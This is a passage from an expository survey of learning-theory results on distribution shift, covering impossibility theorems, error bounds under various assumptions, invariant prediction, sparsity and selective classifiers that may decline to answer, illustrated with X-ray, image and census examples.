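Each environment acts like one toss of a coin. Suppose 55% of hospitals would count a certain faint shadow as pneumonia. A million films from one hospital show how that hospital labels the shadow, but they count as only one observation of what most hospitals do. When environments are almost evenly split, the square root is the smaller term, so cutting this minimum excess error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many environments. Because the value of the constant c isn't stated, the formula can't be used to calculate how many environments are enough for a particular task.

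Wang and colleagues also ran experiments on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the model has to tell low digits from high ones. They reversed a quarter of the labels at random and varied the strength of the link between colour and label across environments. In the test environment colour was uninformative, so the best possible accuracy was about 75%. Ordinary training reached 67.0% with 4 environments, 73.9% with 48 and 74.4% with 192. These results fit the theorem but don't test the rate it gives. The researchers drew the strength of the colour link in each training environment evenly from the whole range, so with many environments colour and label were almost unrelated in the pooled data, and using colour would have done little to improve a model's accuracy on that data.

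### A growing region of known labels

The theorems so far rely on probabilities, noise or limited samples. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an impossibility result without any of them. Its input space is infinite but can be numbered, like the whole numbers. Each rule labels every input 0 or 1, and the target rule belongs to a hypothesis class that the learner knows.

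At level 1, the learner receives the correct label of every input in a finite region. Each later level adds more labelled inputs to the region, and every input appears at some level. The region could grow by adding new patient populations or longer inputs. At each level, the learner has seen every input in the region and none outside it. The learner succeeds from level N if, at that level and every later one, it outputs a rule that is correct on all inputs, seen and unseen.

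Yang and colleagues then set four goals, labelled A1 to A4, which differ in what N may depend on. The order of the quantifiers matters, as it does in everyday statements. "For every person there is a day that is their birthday" is true, but "there is a day that is every person's birthday" is false.

| Goal | What the level N may depend on | When some learner can achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | the target rule and the sequence | the class is countable |
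| A2 | the sequence only | the class is finite |
| A3 | the target rule only | the input space is finite |
| A4 | neither | the input space is finite |

The last two rows are for classes with at least three rules.

A class of rules is countable if its rules can be put in a numbered list. The class of all rules that a computer program can compute is countable, so A1 seems to be a very broad guarantee. The learner that achieves it outputs the first rule on the list that fits the labels so far. If the target is the fortieth rule, only 39 rules come before it. Each differs from the target on some input, and the sequence eventually reveals all those inputs. From then on, the learner outputs the target, but it generally can't tell when it has found it.

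An example by Yang and colleagues shows why. The inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, revealed in that order. The class contains the all-zero rule, which labels every input 0, and, for each number i, a rule that labels only i as 1. The learner's list starts with the all-zero rule, so if that rule is the target, the learner is right from level 1 onwards. After a thousand labels, all of them 0, the rule that labels only input 1,001 as 1 still fits, and so do infinitely many others. No finite number of labels eliminates all the rivals, so the learner is right because of the order of its list, which is its inductive bias.

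If the target is instead the rule that is 1 only at input 1,001, the same learner outputs the wrong rule for a thousand levels while predicting every newly revealed label correctly. Its record at level 1,000 is the same as if the target were the all-zero rule. Only observing a 1 settles which rule is correct. On this class the learner makes at most one wrong prediction, whatever the target, but there is no level by which anyone can be sure that the mistake won't come later.

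That is why A2 requires a finite class. Any two rules differ on some input, and if the class is finite, then by some level the sequence includes a distinguishing input for every pair. The finite number of labels available at any level can't separate infinitely many rules.

### Three rules are enough for failure

Goals A3 and A4 require a level that works for every sequence, which means choosing the amount of training data without knowing which inputs will be seen. Yang and colleagues prove that this is impossible on an infinite input space for every class with more than two rules.

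The proof starts with any three rules in the class. Each input has only two possible labels, so at least two of the rules agree on it. There are infinitely many inputs and only three ways to pair the rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. A sequence can begin with a million of those inputs. After a million labels, the learner has the same data whichever rule of the pair is the target, so its output is wrong for at least one of them. The same construction works for any other number of labels.

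For example, a class might contain only three rules: one that is always 0, one that is 1 only at input 1, and one that is 1 only at input 2. If the learner sees the inputs in their natural order, two labels identify the target. But if the sequence begins with inputs 3 to 1,000,002, the first million labels are all 0 and rule out none of the three. The difference comes from the order of the inputs, not from the size of the class or the skill of the learner.

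Even when only a small set of rules is possible, a guarantee also needs an assumption about how the seen inputs relate to the unseen ones. The reply to Wolpert that real problems don't involve every possible rule therefore fails here.

One exception is a class of two rules that agree on only finitely many inputs. If they agree on ten inputs, labels for any eleven different inputs identify the target. The other exception is a finite input space, but this helps little with images. By the same argument, some pair among any three rules agrees on at least a third of all inputs, and a third of all possible images is still far more than anyone can label.

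Tolerating some error doesn't restore the guarantee either. Suppose that 30% of cases in use are input 1, and that the learner can't yet tell the all-zero rule from the rule that outputs 1 only on that input. The learner's error rates under the two rules add up to at least 30%, so one of them is at least 15%. For a fixed sequence, the error of any rule that fits the seen labels shrinks towards zero as the seen region comes to cover nearly all the cases in use. But no number of levels fixed in advance is enough for every sequence.

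Yang and colleagues also replace the regions with random training examples. If the class is finite and every input has some chance of appearing in training, one sample size works for all targets. For example, if there are three rules and a random example has at least a 1% chance of distinguishing any given pair, 1,000 examples identify the target with a probability above 99.9%. If some inputs can't appear in training, the guarantee can fail even when infinitely many others can, because two rules may agree on all the inputs that can appear.

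### Adding longer numbers than the training data contained

A model trained to add five-digit numbers may fit its training data perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers. Yang and colleagues treat this problem, called length generalisation, as a case of their framework in which the regions are ordered by length. The learner sees the correct label for every string of up to N symbols and must correctly label all longer strings.

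Addition fits this form if each string is a written sum, labelled as correct or incorrect. One candidate rule is ordinary addition. Another keeps only the last five digits of each number before adding, so that 123,456 + 1 comes out as 23,457. The two rules agree on all sums of numbers with up to five digits, so no amount of training data of that length can distinguish them.

Infinitely many rules exist for strings of unlimited length, so no single training length works for all targets. Researchers therefore sort the rules by complexity and ask what training length is enough to tell apart all the rules up to a given complexity. Finite automata are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. Strings of length up to 2q − 2 are enough to identify any target that an automaton with q states can compute. For 10 states and two symbols, that means 524,286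 strings of length up to 18.

For some richer classes, including one type of grammar and one family of programs used as a stand-in for transformers (the architecture behind today's language models), no computer program can calculate a sufficient length from s. If a program could do so for the grammars, we could decide whether any two of them describe the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that length. Computer scientists have proved that no program can decide this for every pair.

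Where a length bound exists, it guarantees that training up to a given length is enough if the target rule has complexity at most s. The developer has to justify that assumption about complexity with something other than the data. The bound also applies only when inputs are ordered by length. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any infinite class sorted by complexity and any growth rate chosen in advance, the same inputs can be reordered so that the required training level grows faster than that rate. A length bound therefore gives no guarantee when the harder problems are those with deeper recursion or longer plans.

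### Worst cases and actual systems

All these theorems concern the worst case. In each proof, the unfavourable target or environment may depend on the learner, and the proof does not show how likely that case is in practice. The same learner often succeeds in the twin situation. None of the theorems implies that the pneumonia classifier should do worse in Indiana than at its home hospitals, so Zech and colleagues had to measure its performance to find out.

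Wang and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound, with an unspecified constant, for the worst distribution over environments, which doesn't support a prediction about particular datasets. They nevertheless attribute the poor results of many methods on standard benchmarks to a lack of training environments, and write that their theorem "predicts the failures of future algorithms on these datasets". Their explanation may be right, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

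The worst case deserves more weight when someone is trying to make the model fail. Spammers look for messages that a filter hasn't learned to recognise, which makes them much closer to the adversary in the proofs than a hospital choosing a new scanner. Because the hospital isn't trying to defeat a classifier, a sequence that hides every informative input for a million steps would be very unlikely there. The main results of Yang and colleagues also require exact recovery of the target rule, which is more than most users need, and the theorems don't cover models that may decline to answer.

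Yang and colleagues also show that every countable class has a favourable sequence that reveals enough labels by step m to tell the first m rules on the list apart. Among the cat and dog photos, one labelled picture with a yellow pixel would separate the intended rule from the XOR rule. But someone would have to suspect that the pixel might matter to collect that picture on purpose.

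## Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A developer who thinks the pixel might matter already assumes something about which changes to expect. Several theorems use such assumptions to limit the error rate after a shift. Five assumptions recur in these theorems: that the distributions before and after the shift are close, that no event becomes much more common, that the environments are random draws from one population, that some relation stays the same everywhere, and that only a few features matter.

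### A small distance between the distributions

In the 2010 impossibility theorems, the assumptions that sufficed were similar inputs together with a shared rule that does well on both distributions. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the test error under those two assumptions. In the form that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) discuss in *Domain adaptation*, the bound for a model h is

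test error of h ≤ training error of h + Δ + λ

Both error rates are true rates on a distribution, not rates on a sample. Two rules in the hypothesis class can disagree at different rates under the training and test distributions, and Δ is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. λ is the smallest sum of training error and test error for any single rule in the class.

Let g be the rule with the smallest sum of training and test errors, and call that sum λ. If h is wrong on a test input, either g is also wrong or the two rules disagree. The test error of h is therefore at most the test error of g plus the rate at which h and g disagree on test inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in training by at most Δ. In training they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding these terms shows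 that the test error of h is at most its training error plus Δ plus λ. With a training error of 3%, a Δ of 5 percentage points and a λ of 4%, the test error is at most 12%.

Developers can estimate Δ without any labels, because it depends only on where rules disagree. A sample of inputs from each distribution is enough if the class has a finite VC dimension, so a hospital could use undiagnosed films. Estimating λ requires labels from the test distribution, and Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule does well on both distributions. In the textbook example of concept shift, cats and dogs swap labels but the photos stay the same, so Δ is zero. But each rule's two error rates now add up to 100%, so λ is 1 and the bound is useless.

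The bound can also be loose. Suppose the class contains a single rule, which is wrong on 20% of inputs under both distributions. Δ is zero because there is no second rule to disagree with, λ is 40%, and the bound on the test error is 60%. Mansour and his co-authors prove an alternative bound that keeps Δ but changes the other two terms. It replaces the training error of h with how often h disagrees with the best training rule on training inputs. It replaces λ with the test error of the best test rule plus how often the best training rule and the best test rule disagree on training inputs. For the single-rule class, both disagreements are zero, so the alternative gives 20%. Like the original bound, it needs test labels, because it depends on the best test rule.

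If a few labelled test examples are available, a learner can minimise a weighted average of its error rates on the training and test samples. Ben-David and colleagues show how to choose the weights from the distance between the two distributions, the two sample sizes and the complexity of the hypothesis class. The resulting error bound is never worse than the bound for using only the test examples or for weighting both error rates equally.

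### A limit on how much likelier events become

Another assumption limits how much more common anything can become. Suppose that no event is more than 100 times likelier under the test distribution than under the training distribution. "The model makes a mistake" is an event, so a model with a training error of 0.1% has a test error of at most 10%. In general,

test error ≤ B × training error

where B is the largest factor by which the shift multiplies the probability of any event. This bound needs no hypothesis class and no shared rule.

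Suppose the NIH and Mount Sinai films differed only in their pneumonia rates, 1.2% at NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai. Pneumonia films would be 28.5 times as common at Mount Sinai, so B would be 28.5 for a move from NIH to Mount Sinai. A model that calls every film healthy would be wrong on 1.2% of films at NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai, so the bound is exact for that model. For a move from Mount Sinai to NIH, B would be only 1.5, because healthy films would become 1.5 times as common and pneumonia films would become rarer.

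A larger B means that the guarantee requires more held-out examples. A developer who sees no mistakes on 3,000 held-out examples can be about 95% confident that the training error is below 0.1%. To limit the test error to 1% when B is 100, the developer needs a training error below 0.01%, and establishing that with the same confidence takes about 30,000 held-out examples without a mistake. Aaronson and colleagues prove a similar result for learning, where the number of training examples needed grows roughly in proportion to B. They also weaken the assumption slightly. For a test error below ε, the limit on amplification has to hold only for events with probability at least ε under the test distribution.

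The assumption fails when the test distribution produces inputs that the training distribution can't, because B is then infinite. Aaronson and colleagues think this describes most of the cases people care about. Even without new inputs, B can be very large when there are many features. If 100 independent features each have a value that becomes 5% more likely, the combination of those values becomes about 131 times as likely. The model's mistakes may not be among the events that became more common, but the bound covers the case where they are.

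Unlabelled test inputs can show that a proposed value of B is too small, for instance if they include many films of a kind that was very rare in training. Confirming that B holds for every possible event is much harder. If a kind of film makes up 10% of the test inputs but none of the 1,000 training films, its training probability could easily be 0.1%, which makes the factor 100, or zero, which makes it infinite.

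### Choosing a model for the worst permitted shift

A learner can also account for shift during training, by looking for the model with the smallest worst-case loss over a stated set of distributions. Researchers call this distributionally robust optimisation. Suppose the set contains every distribution that gives no event more than B times its training probability. The worst of these puts as much probability as it can on the inputs where the model's loss is highest. The worst-case loss is therefore the average loss over the 1/B of the training distribution where loss is highest, which is 1% of it when B is 100.

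If every mistake has a loss of 1, this worst case is B times the training error, capped at 1. The model with the lowest training error then also has the lowest worst-case error, so robust optimisation gives no reason to choose a different model. Robust optimisation can change the choice when some mistakes have a higher loss than others.

A set built from named environments can lead to a different choice from ordinary training, even when all mistakes count equally. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) compares two rules. One is wrong on 30% of cases in every environment. The other makes no mistakes in half of the environments and is wrong on 50% of cases in the rest. Ordinary training on the pooled data picks the second rule, because its average error is 25%. A learner that minimises the worst error across environments picks the first. Its 30% limit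 also holds for any mixture of the training environments, because the error rate on a mixture is a weighted average of the error rates on its parts.

But a new environment may not be a mixture of old ones. In Arjovsky's example with β = 10 and β = 20, minimising the worst training error selects X₂/15 over X₁, although X₂/15 fails badly at β = −200. A developer can enlarge the set of environments by adding altered data, such as inverted copies of ordinary X-rays with their diagnoses unchanged. The guarantee then covers inverted films, but only because someone knew that a department might store films that way.

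### Environments drawn at random

One assumption is that the hospitals in the training data and the hospitals that will later use the model are independent random draws from the same population. Dwork and colleagues study this assumption in a 2025 paper. It resembles the standard assumption for in-distribution learning, but applies to whole environments, here hospitals, instead of single examples.

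One approach sets a tolerable error rate τ, such as 30%, and a margin α, such as 5 percentage points. It assumes that some rule in the class has an error rate of at most τ − α, here 25%, in every environment, and assumes nothing else about how the environments are related. The learner has to find a model whose error rate exceeds τ in only a small share of environments. This is more informative than a low average error rate. If the environments are hospitals, for example, a model with an average error rate of 25% might be perfect in three-quarters of them and always wrong in the rest.

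The number of environments the learner needs depends on the domain shattering dimension, G. The class shatters a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some rule in the class has an error below τ − α in every environment in one group and above τ in every environment in the other. G is the size of the largest set the class shatters. When G is large, the class contains many rules that do well in some hospitals and badly in others, so success in the training hospitals is weaker evidence about the rest.

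The learner in their theorem picks the rule with the smallest worst-case error over n training environments, using enough data from each to measure errors accurately. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of environments where its error exceeds τ is at most a constant times

(G · log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Doubling the number of training environments therefore halves the share of failures, up to logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better in general, although that proof adds a few environments to the family.

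For a class with VC dimension d, G is at most of order d · log(1/α), so any class that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable from random environments. G can be far smaller if the environments are alike. Suppose all hospitals label films by the same rule, and at each one every kind of film is between 0.92 and 1.08 times as common as in some reference hospital. A rule that is wrong on less than 25% of films in one hospital is then wrong on less than 29.4% in any other. No rule can have an error rate below 25% in one hospital and above 30% in another, so G is at most 1.

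The margin α is important. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies models that may output several labels at once. A model succeeds in an environment if, for every label, its output includes that label often enough when it is the right one, with no margin between success and failure. Without a margin, linear models with two or more input features can shatter any number of environments, so success in the training environments may not carry over to new ones, however many environments the model is trained on. This is consistent with the 2025 bound on G, which grows without limit as α shrinks to zero. The guarantee returns if the inputs with a given label follow a bell curve in every environment, and that curve can move or change size between environments but not change shape.

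Research hospitals with digital archives are more likely to contribute data than small rural clinics, so real datasets are not random samples of hospitals. Recruiting more hospitals in the same way repeats the bias. Developers also have no easy way to calculate G, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge. Even with random sampling, the guarantee allows some failures. If 300 randomly drawn sources of cat and dog photos all have a red pixel, a developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of sources have a yellow one, but the model may still fail on photos from those sources.

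Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, let an adversary choose the environments instead of drawing them at random. They consider every rule whose error is at most β in all the training environments, and require the learner's model to do nearly as well in any new environment as whichever of these rules does worst there. This guarantee is useful only when all these rules do well in the new environment. In the photo example, the rules include the XOR rule, which is always wrong on yellow pixels, so the guarantee allows an error of 100%. The researchers explain that without assumptions linking the environments, "the source data provide no basis for preferring one surviving hypothesis over another".

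In the bounds of Dwork and colleagues, the number of labelled examples that the learner needs from k training environments grows in proportion to k · d, up to logarithmic factors. If a rule may stay on the list despite failing in a share γ of the environments, 1/γ replaces k. For 1,000 hospitals and γ = 1%, this cuts the data needed to about a tenth, but the list is longer and its worst rule may be worse. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, labelled examples from the new environment don't reduce the data needed from the old ones until there are enough to train a model on those examples alone.

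### A relation that stays the same

The theorems about random environments don't say which patterns will carry over to a new one. Other researchers try to identify such patterns by looking for a relation that is the same in every training environment. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, state the assumption behind invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016. In every environment,

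Y = μ + γ · X + noise

Under this assumption, the outcome in every environment is μ + γ · X plus noise, where μ and the weights γ are the same in every environment and some weights may be zero. The noise has mean zero, has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the features with non-zero weights. The distribution of X can change in any way. A model that predicts μ + γ · X then has the same mean squared error in every environment, equal to the variance of the noise.

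Arjovsky's example shows how a learner can use this. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a slope of 1 and an error of 1 in both training environments. The best slope for predicting Y from X₂ alone is about 0.10 when β = 10 and about 0.05 when β = 20, so this rule is not invariant. The best prediction from both features is (X₁ + βX₂)/(1 + β²), which also changes with β. Always predicting the average of Y is invariant too, but its error is 2. The learner therefore has to choose the most accurate invariant rule, which is the one based on X₁.

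This works when the useful features are already separate columns in the data, but an image has no column for "shape". Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, therefore learns the features as well. It looks for a transformation of the raw input after which the same final classifier is best in every training environment.

Causal relations are natural candidates for invariance. If pneumonia causes a certain shadow, moving the X-ray machine to another ward shouldn't change that. But Zheng and Teng warn that the features in an invariant relation need not be the causes of Y. Their causal version of the assumption also excludes hidden factors that affect the relation, and they concede that real data are often more complicated. In the X-ray study, Mount Sinai's labelling software used a looser standard, so even the relation between lungs and labels changed, and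 no rule based on the lungs would have been exactly invariant across those hospitals.

Labelled data from several environments can refute a claim of invariance by showing that the relation changes, but a relation that has stayed the same so far may still change in the next environment. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues credit Rosenfeld and others (2021) with identifying formal settings in which invariance methods can't fundamentally improve on ordinary training on pooled data.

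A small calculation shows one way a search for invariance can go wrong. Suppose half of all photos show cows and half show camels. An animal's shape identifies it correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Two spurious features, background and lighting, also predict the animal, and their errors are independent of each other. In one training environment, background is right 90% of the time and lighting 80%. In the other, the two rates are swapped.

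| Environment | Background right | Lighting right | Chance of a cow when both point to "cow" | Accuracy of the two features together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 90% | 80% | 97.3% | 85% |
| Training 2 | 80% | 90% | 97.3% | 85% |
| New | 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 10% |

The accuracy in the last column assumes that the model follows the two features when they agree and guesses when they don't. Neither feature is invariant alone, but the number of features pointing to "cow" has exactly the same relation to the animal in both training environments. This count also predicts the animal better than shape does, so a learner that picks the most accurate invariant rule will use it, and the rule will fail in the new environment. A third training environment with rates of 90% and 60% would have exposed the problem, because the chance of a cow when both features point to one would have been 93.1%.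 With more spurious features, there are more ways for their changes to cancel out, so the learner may need many more environments.

This kind of search can't help if the training environments don't vary in the relevant respect. If every environment has red pixels, for example, the XOR rule is as invariant as the intended one. Zheng and Teng argue that larger differences between training environments make invariant prediction easier, even with ordinary training. In their regression example, a spurious feature equals Y plus noise of variance c, and the noise in Y has variance b. Ordinary regression gives the spurious feature a weight of b/(b + c), so a noisier feature has less influence. Its weight is one half when c equals b, and 1% when c is 99 times b.

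An invariant rule may also be too inaccurate to use. Tsibulsky and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that is 60% accurate for every patient population.

### Few relevant features

The sparsity theorem by Aaronson and colleagues assumes that the target rule depends on at most k of the n input features. The learner considers only rules that also use at most k features. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules available for any particular k features. Leaving out some slower-growing factors, the number of training examples needed is of order

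(d + k · log n) / ε

With high probability, every such rule that fits all the training examples then has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. The same bound holds on every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by the target rule or the fitted rule. There are at most 2k of these features, and all the others can change in any way.

The proof uses the fact that only those features affect whether the two rules disagree on an input. If the features' joint distribution stays the same, so does the probability of a disagreement, which is the fitted rule's error rate.

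The learner doesn't need to know in advance which features matter. The term k · log n accounts for the examples needed to find them, and it grows slowly with the total number of features, n. With ten relevant features out of a million, it is about 138 (using natural logarithms), and with ten out of a trillion, only about 276. The theorem includes an unspecified constant, so these numbers don't give an actual sample size.

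The red-pixel photos show how this differs from the distance and amplification bounds. The rule x and the rule x XOR y agree on every red photo and disagree on every yellow one, so Δ is 1. The training error is zero, and λ is zero because the rule x is always right, so the distance bound of 100% comes entirely from Δ. The amplification bound also fails, because the probability of a yellow pixel rises from 0 to 1, which no finite B allows.

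We can apply the sparsity theorem by treating the animal and the pixel's colour as two of the features. If the network learned the rule x, both it and the target rule use only the animal. The mix of cats and dogs has not changed, so the network's error is at most ε whatever the colour of the pixel. If the network learned x XOR y, the pixel also has to match. It doesn't, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that network, which is wrong every time.

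Setting k = 1 would exclude the XOR rule, because that rule needs two features. Aaronson and colleagues exclude "grue" in the same way, since a grue-like rule needs the date as well as the kind of stone. Both exclusions depend on which features the learner treats as basic.

### Finding out which features the model uses

Checking that the features that matter have stayed the same is not enough for a guarantee. With the XOR rule, the animals are the same as before, but the network also uses a feature that changed. Aaronson and colleagues point out that two rules that fit the training data equally well can have guarantees for different families of test distributions. The class of shifts that a robustness claim covers therefore depends on what the trained model happened to learn.

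To use the theorem, someone has to find out which features the model uses. Held-out photos from the same source can't reveal this. For a linear model, a developer can read the list of non-zero weights. For a deep network, they have to investigate the model's mechanism, or at least run experiments that change one feature at a time. The pneumonia network could identify which hospital a film came from, partly from the metal tokens, and those cues changed with the move to Indiana. A developer who believed the network used only the lungs might have wrongly expected the theorem to cover that move.

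The theorem requires the joint distribution of the relevant features to match, so comparing them one at a time isn't enough either. Suppose two features, a and b, are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time, both before and after the shift. In training they are always equal, and afterwards they are always opposite. If the target rule is a and the model learned b, its error rate rises from 0% to 100%, although neither feature's own distribution has changed.

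An experiment by Aaronson and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They trained linear classifiers on 2024 census survey data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested the classifiers on people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty on the weights controlled how many each model used. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

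| Columns used | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| about 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| about 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

A test in California alone would not have shown which model would do better in Texas. The result agrees with the theorem but doesn't show that its condition holds. The researchers compared the two states one column at a time, and nobody knows which columns the true rule depends on. Some categories also appeared only in California, so the researchers had to fill those columns with zeros for every Texan, which may account for part of the drop.

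No single pixel identifies the animal in an image, so Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on k weighted sums of the inputs. The distributions then have to match on the weighted sums that the model and the target rule use. For a broad family of such rules, the bound on the data needed grows with k · n instead of k · log n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 input values. With k = 10, k · log n is about 119, while k · n is about 1.5 million. The researchers show that growth in proportion to n is unavoidable in general.

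They also relax the requirement that the relevant features match exactly and that some rule fits perfectly. Suppose no event involving the relevant features becomes more than B times as likely. Let "opt" be the lowest training error that any k-feature rule can achieve, and let λ be the smallest sum of training and test error, as before. The test error is then at most

B · (opt + λ) + ε

If opt is 2%, λ is 5% and ε is 1%, the limit is 8% when B is 1 and 15% when B is 2. The relevant features now include those of the rule with the smallest sum, so identifying them and estimating λ both require knowledge of the test labels.

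### Too strong to hold or too weak to help

Arjovsky wants assumptions that are both realistic and useful, and the amplification bound shows how these aims conflict. The bound limits test error to B times the training error, so a model with a training error of 0.1% has a test error of at most 0.1% if B is 1, 10% if B is 100 and 100% if B is 1,000. Setting B to 1 assumes that nothing has changed, which is rarely true. Setting it to 1,000 is much more plausible, but a limit of 100% guarantees nothing.

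The number of features, k, in the sparsity theorem works in a similar way. Few real tasks have a target rule that depends on only one feature. But if k equals n, the model may use every feature, and the theorem covers only test distributions identical to the training distribution. In the distance bound, a larger hypothesis class can only lower λ, because it has more rules to choose from, and can only raise Δ, because it has more pairs of rules that might disagree.

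Assumptions also differ in what they hold fixed, so they can't always be ranked from weak to strong. The exact sparsity theorem allows the pixel to change completely, which no finite B allows. But it allows no change in the relevant features, while B = 100 allows a great deal. A developer has to decide which kind of change is likely.

That decision depends on knowledge of the task. Arjovsky concludes that no method works for every shift, because an assumption that holds for one task can be completely false for another. A hospital that expects a winter wave of pneumonia can estimate B from previous winters, if the disease looks the same on an X-ray. A hospital replacing its scanner may know that the new machine changes the brightness of films and the marks in their corners. The sparsity theorem suits that case if someone can show that the model uses neither. If the hospital also changes what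 its radiologists count as pneumonia, neither argument applies, because the target rule has changed.

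## Whether declining to answer removes the need for assumptions

The guarantees so far are for models that must answer every input. A radiologist who can't read a film can ask for a second opinion, and a developer can give a classifier a similar option by adding the output "I don't know". A model with this option is called a selective classifier. A classifier that refused every input would make no mistakes, so a useful guarantee has to limit refusals as well as errors.

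In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove such a guarantee for any change in the inputs, including changes an attacker chooses. This seems at first to contradict the claim that robustness always rests on assumptions.

### Finding the inputs to refuse

The learner receives n labelled examples from the training distribution, n unlabelled inputs from the test distribution and a hypothesis class with VC dimension d. The algorithm, called Rejectron, has four steps:

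1. Choose the rule h in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible.
3. If the two rules disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2 with the inputs that remain.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer everything not yet refused.

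Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

The limit on errors comes from the assumption that the target rule is in the class. The target rule fits the training examples, so the search considers it. If h answered more than a share ε of the test inputs wrongly, the target rule would disagree with h on those inputs and the search would continue. The learner does not need to identify the target rule.

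The limit on refusals comes from the training examples. Every rule that the search finds agrees with h on all of them, so the algorithm never refuses a training example. Because the VC dimension is limited, it also rarely refuses fresh inputs from the training distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong and the share of fresh training-distribution inputs that it refuses are both at most

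√(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

when ε is set to this value. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 6% with 100,000 examples of each kind and about 2% with a million.

A stricter learner would answer only where all the rules in its class that fit the training data agree, so it would never be wrong if the class contained the target rule. But Goldwasser and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a learner that must never err and rarely refuse can need exponentially many examples, even for rectangles and with no shift. Rejectron avoids this by allowing a few errors and using the test inputs.

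Looking at the test inputs also helps against attackers. A spammer who finds one message that a filter misclassifies can send it thousands of times, and a filter that judges each message alone will be wrong every time. Rejectron can refuse the copies because they make up a large share of the test inputs on which rules that fit the training data disagree.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, then built one test set that included capitals and another that included thousands of near-identical copies of misclassified images. Their method trained a second model to tell training images from test images, and refused images that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on either set and refused few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing selective classifier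 that doesn't use test inputs, misclassified only 0.8% of the images it answered in the set with capitals, but it failed on the copies.

### What the guarantee still assumes

In the red-pixel example, Rejectron's results depend on the hypothesis class, even though the training photos and the shift stay the same. If the class contains both the rule x and the rule x XOR y, Rejectron refuses every test photo, because the two rules disagree on every yellow pixel. It makes no mistakes, but it is no use for sorting yellow-pixel photos. If x is the only rule in the class that fits the training photos, Rejectron answers every photo correctly. If x XOR y is the only one that fits, Rejectron has no other rule to compare it with, so it refuses no photos and answers every one wrongly.

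Refusals therefore become more common as the class becomes richer. In the oatmeal example, a class of all possible rules includes one that contradicts h on all four unseen kinds of bowl, so Rejectron refuses all four. The numerical guarantee also weakens, and if d is as large as n, the limit above exceeds 100%.

The theorem limits refusals on the test distribution only indirectly. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the test refusal rate is at most the training refusal rate plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. When the supports don't overlap, this distance is 1 and the model may refuse everything. Inputs that are at most ten times as common in the test distribution as in the training distribution can add at most ten times the training refusal rate to the test refusal rate. A model that refuses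 2% of films at its home hospital might therefore refuse up to 20% of a new hospital's films because of such inputs alone.

The target rule also has to stay the same. If cats and dogs swap labels, the photos don't change, so Rejectron doesn't refuse them and gets nearly all of them wrong. The learner needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new source as well. A hospital could collect one after buying a scanner, but that batch would not cover the next scanner. When answers are needed immediately, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the method afterwards, for instance once a day, and sending the refused images to people for inspection.

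They write that if no rule in the class is perfect, "the test distribution must somehow be related to the training distribution". They assume that some rule has an error of at most η on both distributions, which is similar to the shared-rule assumption in domain adaptation. Even then, no learner can always keep both its test error and its refusal rate on the training distribution below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

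Refusal can also harm people whose data are missing from training. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that classify gender from photographs and are much less accurate on dark-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more diverse data in such cases, or not using machine learning at all, because refusing more often for some groups than others can be harmful too.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test distribution

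A developer may want to know whether a model is fit for a new hospital at all, instead of which films it should skip. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. It either rejects the test distribution or accepts it and supplies a model. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

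- Soundness: if it accepts, the model's test error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Completeness prevents the learner from always rejecting, but it applies only when the inputs have not shifted. A learner could reject every shifted distribution, including harmless ones, and still satisfy the definition.

A selective classifier gives a learner of this kind, which accepts when the classifier refuses few test inputs. The distance bound from domain adaptation gives another, which accepts when Δ is small. But all known algorithms for calculating Δ take exponential time, even for linear boundaries, so Klivans and colleagues look for faster tests.

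One of their tests compares the averages of features, and of products of features, in the two sets of inputs. If they match closely enough, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the prediction. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same in both distributions. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal in training and always opposite afterwards, the average of their product falls from 1/2 to 0, so a test that includes products detects the shift.

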